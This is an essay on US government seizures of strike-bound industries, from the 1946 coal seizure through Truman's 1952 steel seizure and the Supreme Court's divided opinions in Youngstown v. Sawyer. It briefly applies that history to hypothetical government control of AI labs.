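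While the government held the coal mines, Interior Secretary Julius Krug negotiated a contract directly with John L. Lewis, the president of the United Mine Workers. It raised wages and created a welfare and retirement fund that the mine owners had been resisting. The owners kept such a fund in the contract they signed after the government left in 1947, so the temporary seizure permanently changed what they paid for.

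Lewis soon wanted better terms, and in November 1946 he gave notice that he considered the contract with Krug over. At the government's request, a court ordered him to withdraw the notice. He ignored the order, and the miners stopped work. A federal judge in Washington found Lewis and the union in contempt and fined him $10,000 and the union $3.5 million. Lewis sent the miners back to work a few days later.

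The union's main defense was the Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932, which stripped federal courts of most of their power to issue injunctions in labor disputes. In United States v. United Mine Workers (1947), five justices of the Supreme Court held that the act did not apply to the government's dealings with its own employees, and that the miners counted as government employees even though private managers still ran the mines day to day. The justices who disagreed on this point thought the dispute was still essentially between miners and mine owners. One of them, Frankfurter, read the history of the 1943 act as showing that Congress had considered letting courts issue injunctions in seized plants and had decided not to. He later used legislative history in much the same way in the steel case.

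A slightly different majority, which included Frankfurter and Jackson, held that Lewis and the union had to obey the order until a court overturned it, even if the judge should never have issued it. The Court upheld Lewis's fine and cut the union's to $700,000, but the union would owe the other $2.8 million if it did not promptly comply.

Mine Workers shows that once a seizure is legally in place, courts can forbid a strike they otherwise could not, and punish it with heavy fines. But the case offers little guidance on whether a president may seize an industry on his own authority, since Truman had taken the mines under the 1943 act. An injunction against a strike also does not keep people from resigning one at a time.

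### Who bears the losses

The Supreme Court did not decide what the government owed for an ordinary strike seizure until United States v. Pewee Coal Co. in 1951, nearly eight years after the company got its mine back. The government argued that its control had been too slight to count as a taking because it had left the managers in place and done little more than raise the flag. All nine justices rejected that argument, which would have let officials claim full control in dealing with the union but deny it when the owner sought compensation.

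The justices disagreed about what the government owed. Pewee's small award covered extra pay that the government had made it give its miners under a War Labor Board ruling. Justice Hugo Black, writing for four justices, treated the government as the mine's proprietor, normally entitled to the profits and liable for the losses. Justice Stanley Reed would have made the government pay only for losses its own operation caused. The four dissenters did not think the company had proved it was owed anything.

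The Court split four, one and four, so the case gives a seized company a right to compensation but no settled way to calculate it. Under Black's rule, if the government seized a lab that spends far more than it earns, it would take on the whole operating loss from the first day. Under Reed's, it might owe only the costs that its own orders had added.

### The power Congress left out in 1947

Congress took up strikes again in 1947, with the previous winter's coal and telephone strikes in mind and the 1943 act about to expire. It passed the Labor Management Relations Act, generally called the Taft-Hartley Act after its sponsors, which became law in June over Truman's veto. The government's last authority to operate plants seized under the 1943 act ran out one week later.

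The act set up a procedure for strikes that threatened the national health or safety. The president first appoints a board of inquiry, which reports on the facts of the dispute. He may then direct the Attorney General to ask a federal court for an injunction, which can stop the strike for up to 80 days. During that time the two sides keep negotiating, the board reports again, and the workers vote by secret ballot on the employer's final offer. If the two sides still have no agreement when the injunction ends, the workers are free to strike. The president must then report to Congress and may recommend further action.

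Congress deliberately left seizure out of this procedure. The House debated an amendment that would have let the president take over any industry where a shutdown threatened public health or security, and voted it down by more than three to one. The Senate Labor Committee also considered and rejected a general seizure power.

Senator Robert Taft gave two reasons for leaving out a standing power of seizure. First, it would spoil negotiations, because whichever side expected a better deal from the government would stop bargaining seriously and wait for the takeover. Second, Congress could act when a real emergency came, and 80 days would be long enough to decide what to do. Taft had thought of drafting a bill that would let the government seize plants, trucks, and even the unions' treasuries in a general strike, but he did not want such a law on the books in advance.

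Truman attacked this part of the act in his veto message. He wrote that handing an unresolved strike to Congress would turn a dispute over contract terms into a political fight, and that "one could scarcely devise a less effective method for discouraging critical strikes." He assumed that after the 80 days it would be up to Congress to act next.

Still, the Taft-Hartley Act does not explicitly forbid a president to seize a plant. Congress had refused to grant the power, which is not quite the same as prohibiting it, and the administration relied on that difference. In February 1949, when Truman was trying to replace the act, Attorney General Tom Clark told the Senate Labor Committee that the president's inherent power to deal with national emergencies was "exceedingly great." One of the two authorities he cited was Mine Workers, although the president had acted under a statute in that case.

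### The railroads again

Taft-Hartley's emergency procedure did not apply to the railroads, which had their own labor law, but Congress had never repealed the 1916 provision on wartime transportation. Truman used that provision to seize the railroads in May 1948 and head off a national strike, three years after the fighting in Europe ended. He used it again in August 1950, two months into the Korean War, when the conductors and trainmen threatened to walk out. The Secretary of the Army took charge of the lines, while the companies' own managers kept running the trains.

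The 1950 railroad seizure lasted until May 1952. For 21 months the government was the unions' nominal employer, and they could not strike without risking contempt of court while the dispute over pay and hours continued. Taft had feared that the side with more to gain from a takeover would stop bargaining, and railroad workers came to believe that the companies had done so. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's record of the steel case, lawyers for the Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and other rail unions argued in support of the steel companies in May 1952. The unions had recent experience of a presidential seizure and wanted the Court to prevent another.

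## Truman takes the steel mills, April to July 1952

Truman still held the railroads under the 1916 provision when he seized most of the country's steel mills on the night of April 8, 1952. He cited no particular statute for the steel seizure. It grew out of a dispute over pay and prices, both of which the government controlled during the Korean War. The Wage Stabilization Board reviewed raises, and the Office of Price Stabilization limited what companies could charge. The steel companies would not agree to a raise until they knew how much more they could charge for steel.

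The companies' contract with the United Steelworkers expired at the end of 1951. The workers had last received a raise in December 1950, and prices had gone up since. They wanted wages and benefits worth an estimated 30 to 50 cents more an hour, though one company president put the cost at $1.08. The companies said they could not afford any increase unless they could charge more for steel. Truman sent the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board on December 22, and the union agreed to keep working while the board studied it.

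On March 20 the board recommended a raise of 12.5 cents an hour backdated to January, another 2.5 cents at the end of June, and 2.5 cents more the following January. It also recommended better benefits and a union shop, which would require every worker to join the union. The usual estimate of the whole package was 26 cents an hour. All six industry members of the board voted against it. The union accepted the recommendations as a basis for settlement, while the companies said they would need to charge $12 a ton more for steel.

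Truman called this demand "about the most outrageous thing I ever heard of" in a broadcast archived by the Truman Library (1952). By his figures, the companies were making a profit of $19.50 a ton, up from a little over $11 in the three years before the war. The board's package would cost them $4 or $5 a ton. The Capehart amendment, a 1951 change to the price control law, already entitled them to a price increase of almost $3 a ton to cover earlier costs. Truman concluded that they could pay for the whole package and still earn $17 or $18 a ton.

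The gap was much smaller in private. On April 3 the price control director, Ellis Arnall, secretly offered the companies a price increase of $4.50 a ton, but they wanted at least $5.50. Truman's mobilization director, Charles E. Wilson, thought the board's package would upset the economy and believed he had Truman's permission to negotiate a larger price increase. When Truman denied giving it, Wilson resigned. Talks between the companies and the union collapsed on April 4, and the union called a strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9.

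### The choices on April 8

Truman did not seek a Taft-Hartley injunction, as many people had expected him to. He told his radio audience that the mills would be shut for the week or two that the board of inquiry first needed to report. The union had already postponed its strike for 99 days, longer than the 80 a court could have required. In an April 21 letter to the Senate, archived by the Truman Library (1952), he added that an injunction would be unfair because it would hold the workers to their old wages.

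Truman's point about the delay is weaker than it sounds, because the union had put off its strike until April 8 while the wage board finished its work. He could have appointed a board of inquiry in March and had its report before the deadline. His doubt that another 80 days would produce a settlement was better founded.

Truman could also have used an existing seizure law. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 let the government take over a plant that failed to fill a compulsory defense order. But the government bought most of its steel indirectly, through the manufacturers of tanks and shells, and Youngstown Sheet & Tube swore that it had never received an order under section 18. Justice Department lawyers also doubted that a strike counted as a failure to fill one. The Defense Production Act allowed the government to requisition property, but through a slower process. Truman relied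 on neither law, according to the encyclopedia article *Steel Seizure Controversy*.

Truman did not ask Congress for a new law before acting. In a message the next morning, archived by the Truman Library (1952), he said that government operation of the mills was "thoroughly distasteful" to him and that he would be glad to work with Congress on legislation, but he did not think immediate action by Congress was essential. He called letting the strike happen "unthinkable" because of its effect on the armed forces. He also rejected meeting the companies' price demands, saying that would wreck price controls throughout the economy.

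Most of Truman's advisers favored seizing the mills under the president's inherent power. It was the quickest way to keep the furnaces running, and it put no pressure on the union, which Truman thought had followed the rules.

### What the order changed

Truman signed the order at 9:50 p.m., forty minutes before he went on the air. The Truman Library's *Executive Order 10340* (1952) lists more than 80 companies, from U.S. Steel to small makers of wire and tubing. It directs Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take any of their plants and other property that he thinks are necessary for national defense, and to operate them or arrange for others to do so. For authority it cites the Constitution, unnamed laws, and Truman's position as president and commander in chief.

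Sawyer took possession at midnight by telegram. He appointed each company's president as "Operating Manager for the United States" and told him to carry on as before, according to the Supreme Court's *Transcript of Record* (1952). The managers had to fly the American flag, post a notice of the takeover, and keep separate accounts for the period of government control. Otherwise they went on selling steel under their companies' names, collecting the money and paying dividends. Sawyer did not seize the companies' coal and metal mines, or any railroads covered by the railway labor law.

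Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer now had legal control of nearly the whole steel industry, but he did not combine companies or move business between them, as McAdoo had done with the railroads. He was to return each plant once national defense no longer required him to hold it and he had reason to believe it would keep running. The seizure was therefore mild by American standards, and much milder than a forced merger.

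The companies mainly feared the clause that let Sawyer set wages and working conditions. Youngstown's director of industrial relations, Herman Spoerer, swore that a raise would cost the company millions of dollars a year and that it could never take the raise back once the government left. He cited the coal industry's experience. Another Youngstown executive, Walter Watson, complained that government agents could now see the company's trade secrets and might reveal them to its competitors.

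The union called off its strike as soon as Truman announced the seizure. Congress and most newspapers were hostile, and some members of Congress called for his impeachment. The Senate soon considered a ban on spending public money to run the mills. In his letter of April 21, Truman acknowledged that Congress could reject his course, but said it should then pass a law providing another solution instead of simply telling him what not to do. Congress did not pass a law approving or ending the seizure.

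### Fifty-five days to a ruling

Lawyers for Youngstown and Republic Steel reached a judge's home less than half an hour after Truman finished speaking. The next day Judge Alexander Holtzoff refused to issue an immediate order blocking the seizure. On April 24 and 25, Judge David Pine heard the companies' requests for a longer-lasting injunction.

Most of the companies' lawyers wanted to argue about the harm the seizure was doing and seemed surprised when Pine asked about the Constitution. The government was more willing to discuss it. In its written opposition, it said that courts were "without power to negate executive action of the President" by injunction. In its brief, it said it could not see how Article II could be read to "limit the Presidential power to meet all emergencies," and added that no court could review the president's finding that an emergency existed.

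Assistant Attorney General Holmes Baldridge then weakened the government's case further. Pine asked whether the Constitution limited the powers of Congress and the courts but not the president's, and Baldridge agreed that this was the government's position. His answer caused an uproar. Truman's allies in Congress disowned it, and Truman acknowledged in a reply to a member of the public that the Constitution limited his powers.

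Pine ruled for the companies on April 29. He held that neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress authorized the seizure, and that earlier presidents' unchallenged seizures could not make this one legal. He rejected the argument that the court lacked power to intervene, because the companies had sued Sawyer, not the president, and courts had often stopped officials who acted without authority.

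The government had also argued that the companies did not need an injunction because they could sue for damages later. Pine disagreed, reasoning that if Sawyer had no authority to take the mills, the government had made no implied promise to pay for them, and the general law on suing the government excluded claims of this kind. On this view, an owner who waits for compensation after an illegal seizure might get nothing, and so has a strong reason to go to court at once.

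Pine accepted that a strike might have "awful results," but thought it would do less harm than a court accepting unlimited presidential power. He noted that nobody had tried the Taft-Hartley Act, and he trusted Congress to pass a new law if that one failed. His first ruling left out U.S. Steel, whose lawyer had asked only for a freeze on wages and working conditions. The company later got permission to drop that narrower request and seek the full injunction.

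The steelworkers walked out after the ruling. On April 30 the federal appeals court in Washington voted 5 to 4 to suspend Pine's injunction, which gave the government time to go to the Supreme Court. The next day the companies asked the same court to forbid wage increases in the meantime, and lost by the same margin. Truman then persuaded the union's president, Philip Murray, to send his members back to work.

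The Supreme Court took the case on May 3, before the appeals court had ruled on whether the seizure was legal. To keep things as they were until it decided, the Court left the mills in government hands but barred any change in wages. Murray and the steel executives were at the White House that day and were close to an agreement. When they heard about the order, the companies backed out. Sawyer could no longer threaten to impose a raise, so they had much less reason to settle.

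The U.S. Supreme Court heard arguments on May 12 and 13. John W. Davis argued for the companies, although he had defended government seizures as Woodrow Wilson's Solicitor General. Truman's Solicitor General, Philip Perlman, reminded the justices that the country was at war. Justices Jackson and Frankfurter replied that Congress had not declared war.

The Court ruled against Truman by 6 to 3 on June 2, 55 days after he signed the order. Unlike the cable companies and Montgomery Ward, the steel companies got a final ruling while the government still held their property, partly because they sued on the first night and the Supreme Court did not wait for the appeals court to rule.

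### The strike and the supply of arms

Truman ordered the mills returned at once. The union called a strike the same day, and about 560,000 workers eventually took part. On June 10, after another round of talks had failed, Truman asked a joint session of Congress for a law that would let him seize the mills again and set fair pay for both owners and workers. The Senate rejected the proposal 47 to 32, then voted 49 to 30 to ask him to use the Taft-Hartley Act (Truman Library, 1952). Truman did not use it. He had just told Congress that an injunction under the act would favor the companies, and that one had failed to reopen the coal mines in 1950.

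Truman began preparing to use section 18 instead. On June 12 the government started placing direct orders for steel, which would allow it to seize the plants that did not fill them. By late July *The New York Times* expected him to act within a week. No court tested the plan, and the earlier doubt about strikes remained. Even so, the plan suggests that Truman could have had a plausible statutory basis for the April seizure if his administration had begun placing orders a few weeks before it.

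The strike also tested the predictions about a steel stoppage that ten officials had given Pine in sworn statements in April. Defense Secretary Robert Lovett wrote that a long stoppage would be "catastrophic" and that even a short one would seriously affect defense programs. Military equipment took 13.5 percent of the country's ordinary carbon steel but 84 percent of its superalloys. Henry Fowler, who ran the agency that rationed industrial materials, estimated that a strike would cut the supply of iron and steel products by about 90 percent. Ammunition production would slow immediately, and after eight weeks the country could make almost no weapons containing steel.

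The strike lasted 53 days, just short of Fowler's eight weeks. By June 17, plants making tanks, trucks, bazooka rockets and mortar shells had closed or shortened their shifts. By early July most stocks of steel were gone, including defense reserves, and on July 22 the Army closed its largest shell-making plant. Steelmakers lost more than 19 million tons of production, about 90 percent of two months' output. The officials had been right about the damage to arms production, though some plants kept running longer than Fowler had feared.

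The evidence that troops in Korea went short is much weaker. In April Truman had warned the Senate that a shutdown of any substantial length would "immediately" reduce their ability to defend themselves. On June 10, eight days into the strike, he told Congress, "We should be able to meet our most critical military needs." The union and the companies had promised to help supply the forces in combat, and some steelworkers went back to work on June 19 to make and deliver urgently needed steel. On July 24 Truman called in Murray and Benjamin Fairless, the head of U.S. Steel, and showed them secret figures that he said proved the strike was crippling the war effort. But he was also trying to force a settlement, so his description of the figures is poor evidence of shortages at the front.

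Murray and Fairless reached an agreement that afternoon. The workers got 16 cents an hour more in wages and about 6 cents in benefits, close to what the wage board had recommended in March. They also got a weaker union shop, in which new employees had to join but could resign after about two weeks. The government let the companies raise prices by about $5.60 a ton. That was less than half of what they had demanded publicly, but ten cents more than the minimum they had asked for privately five days before the seizure.

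## What the Supreme Court decided in 1952, and each justice's reasons

All six justices who ruled against Truman on June 2, 1952 wrote separate opinions, and Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote a seventh for himself and the two other dissenters. The six agreed that the companies should get their mills back but disagreed about why, and in particular about whether a president could ever seize a business without a statute. Two thought a president never could. The other four relied on what Congress had already done about strikes, including its refusal in 1947 to let presidents end them by seizure.

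### Black's opinion for the Court

Justice Hugo Black first explained why the Court should decide the constitutional question so early. Judge Pine had issued only a preliminary injunction, and courts normally avoid constitutional rulings when they can settle a case on other grounds. The government argued that Pine could have done so by refusing the injunction and leaving the companies to sue for compensation. Black agreed with Pine that an owner might not be able to recover money for an unlawful taking. He added that the harm from having the government run a business would be hard, if not impossible, to measure.

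In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), Justice Black started from the premise that the power to issue the seizure order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute expressly allowed the seizure, and Black found none that implicitly did. The Selective Service Act of 1948 and the Defense Production Act did let the president take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them. Its lawyers called the Defense Production Act's procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Black also pointed out that Congress, when it debated the Taft-Hartley Act, had rejected an amendment authorizing emergency seizures.

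The only remaining possible source of authority was the Constitution, and nobody claimed that its text expressly lets presidents seize factories. The government argued that the power followed from three parts of Article II taken together: the executive power, the duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed, and the command of the armed forces. Black first addressed the military power, for which the government had cited cases upholding broad powers for commanders fighting in a theater of war. He allowed that "theater of war" might be an expanding concept, but he would not extend it to a domestic strike. He wrote that dealing with a strike was a job for "lawmakers," not for the military.

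Black then turned to the executive power. The Constitution lets the president recommend and veto laws, but only Congress can make them. In Black's view, Truman had in effect made one. Like many statutes, the order of April 8 opened with reasons, set a policy for others to follow, and authorized an official to write further rules. Congress could have adopted the same policy but had not, so Truman was carrying out his own. Black wrote that even if other presidents had seized businesses without Congress, Congress had not lost its exclusive power to make laws.

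Black's rule is clear, but it fits poorly with what presidents had done. Fisher, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, an encyclopedia entry on the case, calls it far too rigid because earlier presidents had made law without express authority, often with the acquiescence of Congress and the courts. Under this rule, Truman's order was lawmaking, so he would have lost even if Congress had never debated seizure in 1947. Black brought up the debate anyway, which may have made his opinion easier for more cautious justices to join.

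### Frankfurter on statutes and long practice

Justice Felix Frankfurter joined Black's opinion but thought the separation of powers "more complicated and flexible" than Black had made it sound. He wanted to decide as little as possible, so he declined to say what a president could do if Congress had passed no relevant law. He also declined to rule on a seizure for a short, explicitly temporary period that would end automatically unless Congress approved it. Truman's order had no fixed end date. A future president might argue that such a temporary seizure is legal, but a merger of AI labs would be hard to make temporary, since labs that had shared their model weights for a few weeks could not take the knowledge back.

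Frankfurter appended a table of the limits that Congress had attached to each seizure law since 1916. Some laws applied only in wartime or in a defined emergency. Others applied only after the owner had refused an order or negotiations over the use of a plant had failed. Congress often named the agency that would run the property and usually wrote detailed rules on compensation. Frankfurter inferred that Congress considered seizure too drastic a power to grant without close limits.

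Frankfurter gave the most weight to the 1947 debate, and he treated Congress's refusal to grant a seizure power as equivalent to a written ban. He summed up Congress's message to the president as "You may not seize. Please report to us and ask for seizure power" if a specific situation calls for it. He noted that the Court had recently read the legislative history of the same part of the Taft-Hartley Act as part of the law, so Congress did not need to spell out the prohibition.

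Frankfurter also rejected the idea that the Defense Production Act had implicitly restored the power in 1950. Its section on labor disputes dealt with voluntary settlement. During the debate, Senator Irving Ives had told colleagues that Congress would stay in session, apart from short recesses, and could pass whatever law a serious stoppage required.

A rejected amendment is often poor evidence of what Congress wants, because members vote no for different reasons. In 1941, some members voted against a seizure bill because they thought the president already had the power. Frankfurter's reading of the 1947 rejection is more convincing than most such readings, because Senator Taft had explained at length that he wanted Congress to decide each case when it arose.

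Frankfurter differed most from Black on history. He thought a president's powers could grow out of a "systematic, unbroken, executive practice" that Congress had long known about and nobody had questioned. His example was United States v. Midwest Oil Co. (1915), in which the Court let President William Howard Taft withdraw public oil land that Congress had opened to private claims. Presidents had made such withdrawals 252 times over 80 years. Frankfurter found only three seizures comparable to the steel seizure, all within six months in 1941. The government had also owned the oil land, unlike the steel mills.

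### Douglas, Burton and Clark

Justice William O. Douglas joined Black and also argued that any seizure, even one that lasts a week, is a taking that the government must pay for under the Fifth Amendment. Because only Congress can raise revenue, he concluded that only Congress can authorize a seizure. A president might act first and get approval later, as Lincoln had done, but the seizure would be illegal until Congress approved it. Douglas put seizures by the military during wartime operations in a different category. He also noted that Truman, a "kindly President," had used the power to get workers a raise, but another president could use it to hold wages down or to control unions.

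Vinson argued that the companies were sure to be compensated if the taking was otherwise lawful, but that assumes the point in dispute. Douglas cited a 1920 case in which the Court had said that the government owes compensation only if Congress, or an official Congress had given the power, authorized the taking. That supports Judge Pine's view that an owner might get nothing for an illegal seizure, but no other justice adopted Douglas's theory in an opinion of his own.

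Justice Harold Burton, who also joined Black's opinion, reasoned from the procedures Congress had provided, the Taft-Hartley injunction and the Wage Stabilization Board, which Truman had tried. Neither included seizure, and Congress had kept for itself the decision about whether to allow it. Burton did not say what a president could do about an "imminent invasion or threatened attack," and he noted that nobody had defended the seizure as a military command to a nation fighting a total war.

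Of the six justices in the majority, Tom Clark took the broadest view of presidential power. In 1949, as Truman's Attorney General, he had assured senators that the president had inherent power. He agreed with the result in the steel case but did not join Black's opinion. He thought the Constitution gives the president extensive authority in a grave national emergency, with the extent depending on how grave it is. But he also thought the president must follow any specific procedures Congress has laid down for that type of crisis.

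Clark took this rule from Little v. Barreme (1804). Congress had authorized the seizure of American ships sailing to French ports. The president's instructions also covered ships coming from French ports, and a navy captain seized one, the *Flying Fish*. Chief Justice John Marshall thought the president might have been able to order such seizures if Congress had passed no law on the subject. But because Congress had authorized seizing only ships sailing to French ports, the Court unanimously held that the captain's seizure was illegal.

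Clark named three procedures that Congress had made available to Truman:

- The Defense Production Act of 1950 provided for mediation of labor disputes that affected national defense. Truman used this one, through the Wage Stabilization Board. The act let him take real property only through ordinary condemnation proceedings.
- The Taft-Hartley Act provided for an injunction of up to 80 days against a national strike. Truman did not seek one.
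- The Selective Service Act of 1948 let the president place a compulsory order for defense goods and take over a plant whose owner "refuses or fails" to fill it. Truman did not use this one either.

The Selective Service Act mattered most to Clark, because it was the only one of the three laws that would have allowed a quick seizure. He pointed out that the laws of 1916 and 1940 had covered only owners who refused an order, while Congress had extended this one to owners who failed to fill an order. He thought the government could have ordered steel from the mills and had them ship it straight to the makers of planes and tanks, without first buying a mill's whole output. The government had never explained why it did not place such orders.

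Clark also thought there had been enough time. In September 1918, the War Department served a compulsory order on the Federal Enameling & Stamping Company and seized its plant the same day. Clark cited a War Department report that Smith & Wesson, too, had failed to deliver under a compulsory order issued the week before its plant was seized. If the report was accurate, the Smith & Wesson seizure had a firmer basis in statute than Attorney General Biddle later admitted, which makes it even weaker evidence that presidents can act alone.

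### Jackson's three categories

Justice Robert Jackson joined Black's opinion as well, but his own became the more famous of the two, as H2O's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, an online casebook page for law students, observes. Jackson had advised a president himself, and he doubted that judges could define the office by reading clauses in isolation. A president's powers, he wrote, "are not fixed but fluctuate" with those of Congress. He offered three categories, which he called somewhat oversimplified:

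1. The president acts with the express or implied authorization of Congress. His authority is then "at its maximum," since he has all his own power plus all that Congress can delegate. Courts would give a seizure of this kind the strongest presumption of validity. If they struck it down, that would usually mean the federal government as a whole lacked the power.
2. Congress has neither granted the authority nor denied it. The president can rely only on his own powers, but there is a "zone of twilight" in which he and Congress may share authority, or in which nobody is sure who has it. If Congress does nothing, that may sometimes enable or even invite him to act. The outcome will probably depend more on events than on abstract legal theory.
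3. The president acts against the express or implied will of Congress. His power is then "at its lowest ebb," because he has only his own constitutional powers minus any that Congress has over the subject. A court can uphold him only by holding that Congress has no power to act on the matter.

Jackson ruled out the first category because the government conceded that no statute authorized the seizure. He ruled out the second because Congress had already covered the subject with three policies: seizure under the Selective Service Act, condemnation under the Defense Production Act, and the Taft-Hartley procedure for strikes that threatened the general economy. Truman's seizure was inconsistent with all three, which put it in the third category. It could be upheld only if the seizure of strike-bound industries was beyond Congress's control.

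The choice between the second and third categories practically decided the case, and that choice was open to argument. None of the three laws expressly prohibited the president from seizing a steel mill. Jackson read them together as a complete set of options, while Vinson read them as evidence that Congress had no objection to seizure.

Jackson then took up the government's claim that the opening words of Article II grant the president all the executive powers a government can have. He asked why, in that case, the framers had bothered to list such small ones as requiring written opinions from department heads. The government also argued that Truman had gained the power to seize the means of supplying the troops in Korea by sending them there on his own authority. Jackson thought nothing could be more "sinister and alarming" than a rule that let a president increase his control at home by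 sending troops abroad.

Jackson wrote that the president commands the army and navy but is not also commander in chief of "the country, its industries and its inhabitants." Congress has the job of raising and supporting armies. Jackson also pointed to the Third Amendment, which lets the government house soldiers in a private home, even in wartime, only in a manner prescribed by law. If the commander in chief needs a statute to house soldiers in a private home, it is hard to see how that title could let him seize the steel industry without one.

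Jackson also warned about emergency powers in general. The framers knew about emergencies, he wrote, yet the only special power they expressly provided was to suspend habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court, during a rebellion or invasion. He suspected they had feared that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies." He pointed to Germany, whose constitution after the First World War let the president suspend individual rights without the legislature's agreement. German governments used this power more than 250 times in 13 years, until Hitler obtained a suspension that nobody ever lifted. France and Britain had also used emergency rule, but their parliaments granted the powers and could end them.

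Jackson concluded that emergency powers are compatible with free government only if someone other than the executive controls them. Congress could already exercise that control by granting the powers through legislation. In 1939 the Attorney General had listed 99 laws that gave the president special powers in war or emergency, and Congress could add another when it needed to. Jackson wrote that an emergency power without a statute "either has no beginning or it has no end." But he also thought that Congress would let power slip "through its fingers" if it did not deal with crises wisely and in time, and that the Court could not prevent this.

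As Attorney General, Jackson had defended Roosevelt's 1941 seizure of North American Aviation, which Truman's lawyers now treated as their chief precedent. He first pointed to factual differences, such as North American's binding defense contracts and the violent picketing at its plant. He added that Congress had already authorized the seizure of plants that refused government orders, so Roosevelt had acted consistently with its policy. He then wrote that even if the 1941 seizure were a precedent, "I should not bind present judicial judgment by earlier partisan advocacy."

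The second answer is more candid, but Jackson had not simply reversed himself. Even as the president's lawyer, he had accepted that Congress could prohibit a presidential action. In 1940 he advised Roosevelt that Congress had permitted the transfer of old destroyers to Britain but had prohibited the transfer of some small torpedo boats, and Roosevelt sent only the destroyers.

### Vinson's dissent and the answers to it

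Vinson, joined by Justices Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton, thought the majority had given too little weight to the war. American forces had been fighting in Korea for almost two years and had suffered more than 108,000 casualties. Congress had appropriated $130 billion for defense and military aid since the fighting began. According to Defense Secretary Lovett, 35 percent of the output of one form of steel went into ammunition, and 80 percent of that ammunition was going to Korea. The companies had not contradicted the government's sworn statements. Vinson wrote that their lawyer's assurance that the mills would run again "sooner or later" would be little comfort to the troops.

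Vinson's legal argument was more modest than the one government lawyers had made to Judge Pine. He did not claim that presidential power was unlimited, and he was willing to assume that courts could review whether an emergency existed. A strike would have defeated the laws Congress had passed to arm the country and its allies, and the price increase the companies demanded would have defeated its laws to hold down prices. Truman had a duty to execute both sets of laws, and Vinson thought a temporary seizure was the only way left to do it. He compared the seizure to a stay, a judge's order that keeps matters as they are until a court can rule. Truman had reported to Congress the morning after the seizure and said he would accept its decision.

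Vinson cited past practice, starting with George Washington, who called out the militia against tax resisters in Pennsylvania without waiting for the state to ask. He also cited Lincoln's early war measures, Grover Cleveland's use of troops in the Pullman railroad strike, and In re Neagle (1890), in which the Court had held that a president needed no specific statute to assign a bodyguard to a justice. He quoted several pages from the government's brief in Midwest Oil, in which the government argued that a president may act in some fields until Congress has occupied them. John W. Davis, who was now representing the steel companies, had helped write that brief.

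The quotation embarrassed Davis, but it helps Truman less than Vinson thought. The same brief denied that a president has "an authority to disregard the wishes of Congress" once Congress has expressed them, so it supports the seizure only if Congress had not made its wishes known.

Vinson argued that Congress had not ruled out seizure. No statute prohibited it, and the companies admitted that Taft-Hartley's emergency procedure was optional. Congress had since approved a second procedure for defense disputes, through the Wage Stabilization Board, and in 1951 the House had voted 217 to 113 against taking that role away from the board. Truman had completed this second procedure and had delayed the strike for longer than an injunction could have. Congress had also authorized the seizure of steel plants whose owners failed to allocate steel for defense as directed. Vinson reasoned that if Congress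 allowed those seizures, it could hardly have meant to forbid one that kept the whole industry running. He accused the majority of a "messenger-boy concept" of the presidency, in which a president facing disaster may only write to Congress and wait.

The majority did not deny that the strike was dangerous. Douglas agreed that the emergency weighed heavily on the country, but wrote that it "did not create power." Frankfurter made the more practical argument that shutdowns in basic industries do not happen suddenly, and that Congress normally has enough warning to start work on a law. That argument was good in 1952, when Congress was in session and the union had first given notice in December. It would be weaker in a sudden emergency, and an emergency involving an AI system might come with less warning than a strike.

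The majority had the stronger argument about past practice. Frankfurter showed how few earlier seizures resembled this one. Clark noted in a footnote what each of the Court's own earlier decisions had involved. Neagle was about protecting federal officials from violence, and the Pullman case was about an injunction against people forcibly blocking trains and mail. Many presidents had acted boldly without a statute, but that does not show a settled practice of taking over private industry.

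Vinson's point that the seizure was temporary and subject to Congress is harder to dismiss, because Congress could have passed a law to stop it. But a president can veto such a law, and the seizure would then continue unless two-thirds of both houses voted to override. Truman had promised to respect the will of Congress, and a different president might not. The majority's approach instead requires the president to get Congress's approval before a seizure begins.

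### How the votes divide

The Court was less fragmented than its seven opinions might suggest. Tanenhaus (1956), in *The Supreme Court and Presidential Power*, counted only two justices, Black and Douglas, who would limit presidents to powers specifically granted by the Constitution or by statute. The other seven preferred not to rule out every use of inherent power. They split four to three, mainly over whether Congress had forbidden seizure.

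| Question | Yes | No | Left open, or did not rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the steel seizure lawful? | Vinson, Reed, Minton | Black, Frankfurter, Douglas, Jackson, Burton, Clark | |
| Does a president always need specific authority to seize a business? | Black, Douglas | Clark, Vinson, Reed, Minton | Frankfurter, Jackson, Burton |
| Had Congress ruled out seizure in this kind of dispute? | Frankfurter, Jackson, Burton, Clark | Vinson, Reed, Minton | Black, Douglas |

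Jackson is the hardest to place because he rejected an unwritten emergency power almost as firmly as Black did, but his second category leaves room for a president to act when Congress has been silent. Black could go in a different column on the last question because he mentioned the 1947 refusal, although his conclusion did not depend on it.

Black's opinion is binding precedent because five justices supported it: Black himself, Frankfurter, Douglas, Jackson and Burton. (Fisher says that five others joined Black, but the Supreme Court's official report lists Clark as concurring only in the judgment.) The opinion establishes that a president needs authority from a statute or the Constitution, and that neither Truman's military command nor his executive power let him take the mills to prevent a strike. It also establishes that earlier seizures had not taken away Congress's lawmaking power.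 It places no new limit on seizures that Congress authorizes. Jackson's three categories had only his own vote in 1952, so they were not binding then.

Three of the five justices behind Black's opinion also wrote separately on narrower grounds, which gives later courts a reason not to read his broadest statements literally. All six justices in the majority would have accepted the more limited rule that a president may not seize an industry to head off a strike when Congress has provided other procedures and declined to allow seizure.

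If Congress had been silent, Black and Douglas would still have voted against Truman, and the three dissenters would still have voted for him. Clark would have joined the dissenters if he had thought the emergency was grave enough, and Truman would then have needed one more vote from Frankfurter, Jackson or Burton. That vote would probably have been hard to get, because Frankfurter had found only three comparable seizures, Jackson distrusted emergency powers in general, and Burton did not think a steel strike was comparable to an invasion. Truman might well have lost anyway, though probably by a narrower margin. Tanenhaus warns that such speculation is hazardous because so much about the case was peculiar to it, including the lack of a united public behind the president.

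## How the courts have used the steel ruling since 1952

Justice Hugo Black wrote the opinion of the Court in the steel case, but later judges have mostly relied on Justice Robert Jackson's. His three categories became the working test in 1981, in an opinion by William Rehnquist, who had been Jackson's clerk when the Court decided the steel case. In 2008 Chief Justice John Roberts called them the "accepted framework."

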